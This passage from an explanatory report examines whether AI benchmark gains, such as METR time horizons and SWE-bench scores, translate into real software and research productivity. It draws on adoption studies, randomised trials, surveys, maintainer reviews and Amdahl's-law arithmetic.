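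Many errors of this kind have no effect on growth rates. If every human completion time were half its true value, every model's horizon would also be half its true length but would double just as often. Tadepalli's k would also stay the same if he moved the four-hour cutoff in proportion. The error does affect growth rates if it varies with task length, which is plausible because people are more likely to give up on long tasks, and those who finish may be unusually fast.

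There is also a theoretical reason to expect human time to work reasonably well. Toby Ord has suggested that a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute of work a person would need. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Longer tasks would be harder simply because they offer more chances to fail. Assuming a single threshold would also be less arbitrary, because for any required success rate there would be one task length at which the model falls below it.

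Comparing different kinds of work is a bigger problem. Horizons are far shorter for visual computer use than for software, so an hour of human work isn't equally hard for a machine in every field. METR's software tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring. On METR's 16-point messiness scale, they average 3.2 and none scores above 8. AI research includes work of that kind, but also choosing which questions to study and deciding whether a surprising result is real. In a model where tasks complement each other, the ones AI learns most slowly eventually hold back the rest, and METR's horizons may be a poor guide to those tasks.

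## Test scores compared with output in real work

Test scores don't measure how much more people get done with AI. The best data on that come from software development, because the systems that store code also record who changed what and when. Programmers save their work in small steps called commits. They bundle finished work into a pull request, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the shared code. A release is a version packaged for users.

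### One company's attempt to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

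To estimate AI's effect, they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, a 1.5× increase, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, a 1.2× increase, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 divided by 1.2, or 1.25×. The main estimate for the company was 1.46×. Output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the rest of the gain came with continued use.

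The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools, give average gains of just 14% and 18% (converted from logarithms), and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

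Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes also fell slightly. These two shares are crude measures of quality and could miss code that works now but is hard to maintain.

Human review did not keep up with the extra work. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

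Costs rose much faster than output. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7×. That works out to about 12 times as much spending per pull request, although July was the first month with records for the tool and many developers had not started using it yet.

This was a favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance.

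### From lines of code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. To check that this method didn't produce false gains, they ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

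| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The commonly quoted 180% increase in coding activity is the 2.8× figure for commits. The increase in lines of code would suggest that AI had transformed the job, but releases increased by only 30%.

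Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before, X, with human effort, H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight (an invented simplification), the formula for one stage is

output = (½ · X⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Start with X and H both at 1 and leave human effort unchanged. Doubling X raises output 1.21×, and multiplying it by ten raises output 1.26×. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it no further than about 1.26×. Feeding that 1.26× into a second stage of the same kind gives 1.10×, and a third gives 1.05× (arithmetic). In the real process AI also helps with some later stages, so the gains shrink less than this.

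Because releases show only what developers produce, the researchers counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and used ratings or downloads to measure how much people used them. The number of new applications had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces. A growing share had almost no users. The data can't show whether the additional applications are poor or people take time to discover them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

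Another study found a similarly wide gap between the share of code AI writes and the increase in output. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. Much of the AI's code must have replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

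### What a randomised trial found, and why it is hard to repeat

Assigning AI at random avoids the bias that arises when keen or productive people adopt it first. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, allowing AI on some of their tasks and forbidding it on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had believed it was speeding them up. The result describes tools from early 2025 and is now out of date.

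METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers from the original trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial missed work where they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task took. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025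 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. It used assumptions chosen to favour high values, to test how much selection could matter.

Workers report much larger gains in surveys. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value they produced were lower, between 1.4× and 2×, depending on how the question was worded.

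Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose someone with a 40-hour week spends two hours getting an AI to build a data dashboard that would have taken 30 hours by hand. With the other 38 hours of work, the week now contains 68 hours' worth, a speed gain of 1.7×. But if the dashboard was barely worth having, the value of the week's work has hardly changed.

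On one version of the value question, respondents estimated the gain at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. These figures imply growth of about 1.5× in the first year and 1.25× in the second, far below the growth in time horizons. The levels are doubtful, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

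### Would anyone merge the code?

Benchmark scores may also overstate how much useful work AI can do. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, without telling them who wrote each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

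Reviewers can be inconsistent, so the maintainers also judged 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these, so METR divided the AI's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval, for example, scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, and others because they broke different parts of the program or did not fix the bug.

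On average, scores based on maintainers' decisions were 24 percentage points below the automated scores. They also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, a finding that matters more for growth rates but has weaker support. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference in yearly growth falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, which had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would. OpenAI points out that automated tests can also reject valid solutions, because programmers often write them to check one particular change. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

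### How much of AI research does AI do?

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, meaning that it does large chunks under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area.

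Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company's own models made the ratings. Outsiders can't easily check them, and a model may misjudge how much of the work it did.

A share like this can jump even when the underlying change is gradual. Suppose a task counts as AI-led when people do less than 30% of the work. If the human part of every task shrinks from 35% to 25%, the share of AI-led tasks rises from 0% to 100%, even though human work per task falls by less than a third.

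An Anthropic system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, found no sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. The two findings are compatible. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. If half the work becomes ten times faster, a job of 100 hours takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, a speed-up of only 1.8×. With s = 10, the results for different shares are (arithmetic):

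| Share of the work made ten times faster | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.3× |
| 50% | 1.8× |
| 75% | 3.1× |
| 90% | 5.3× |
| 99% | 9.2× |

Even if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. The 64% or so on which it collaborates matters more. If that work went 1.5 times as fast and the AI-led work ten times as fast, the total speed-up would be 1.8×. If the collaborative work went twice as fast instead, the total would be 2.2×. These figures hold only if the index measures shares of working time, and they leave out the wait for experiments to run, which faster coding doesn't shorten.

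The table also suggests that slow progress so far is weak evidence of slow progress later. Raising the share of work that AI speeds up from 26% to 50% adds 0.5 to the overall speedup, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds almost 4. Overall speed could rise sharply if AI can take over the last slow stages.

The same contrast appears in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review had become the constraint, which Anthropic called a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

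Staff estimates suggest larger gains, but they have the same weaknesses as other surveys. METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts a later claim of a fourfold gain because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. It adds that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner.

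Evidence from OpenAI is mixed. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads the company's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat, even though its researchers' use of agents has risen sharply. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more code than an expert could write in 24 hours without AI. Three AI models made the time estimates, which measure the effort needed to reproduce a change. That effort could be large even for code that adds little.

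### Paid work and profits

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated the tasks' value by comparing them with freelance job postings. The value of the typical task rose about 25% over the seven months, or 1.5×/year (calculated). If time horizons doubled every four months, the length of task that models could complete would have grown 3.4× over the same period (calculated).

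The comparison is rough. Users choose which tasks to give the AI, so newcomers with simple requests would lower the average even if experienced users were attempting harder work. The pay for a posted job also covers work the session may not include, such as talking to the client and fixing problems afterwards. And a task's value doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the time it takes a person.

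Anthropic's Economic Index report from January 2026 found that Claude's success rate in actual use falls as tasks get longer, much as it does in benchmarks. Benchmarks can therefore correctly show that long tasks are harder and still overstate how many of them a model could finish in a workplace.

Profits are the measure of real work furthest removed from test scores. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their earnings before interest and tax, the same share as a year earlier, although more large firms were using agents widely. Companies reported only whether there was any effect, so one whose gain grew from 1% of earnings to 5% would count the same in both years. Gains can also go to customers through lower prices, or to AI companies through higher bills. The unchanged share therefore shows that the benefits have not reached profits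 at a larger share of companies, but the benefits may still be growing.

### Lag, bottlenecks or unrepresentative tests

AI may raise productivity only after firms have had time to reorganise their work around it, as happened with computers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the estimated gain grew from 1.51× three months after adoption to 1.99× after nine. But the models also improved over those months, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of time. When they tested a fictitious model release in August 2025, its effect appeared as large as those of the real releases. A better test would give different teams the same unchanging model on randomly chosen dates. If firms mainly need time, output should keep rising as the teams learn.

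If bottlenecks limit output, the gains should be large up to the slow stage and small after it. The GitHub results fit this pattern well, as does the growing load on reviewers at the company. Researchers could test this directly by relieving the bottleneck, for instance by adding reviewers for some randomly chosen teams, and seeing whether releases rise. Merging more code with less review is not enough, because it may lead to faults later or leave code that nobody understands. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests in the public code of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Humans reviewed these less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for it.

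If a benchmark is unrepresentative, the AI will fail at real tasks of the kind it is meant to measure, even where nothing else slows the work down. The maintainers' rejections are evidence of this, and the small gains in old code may be too, since old code is often harder to understand than a benchmark problem. To measure the effect properly, evaluators could draw tasks at random from companies' backlogs, let agents respond to feedback, and have people judge the results without knowing who did the work. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the gap between tests and practice is growing. If the gap stayed constant, the scores would be too high, but their growth would not be misleading.

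Records of how researchers spend their time would also help distinguish between these explanations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track this, along with the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. If bottlenecks are the main explanation, the records should show researchers spending less time writing code and more time checking it and deciding what to do next. If the tests are unrepresentative, the records should show researchers still doing much of the work that benchmarks suggest AI can handle.
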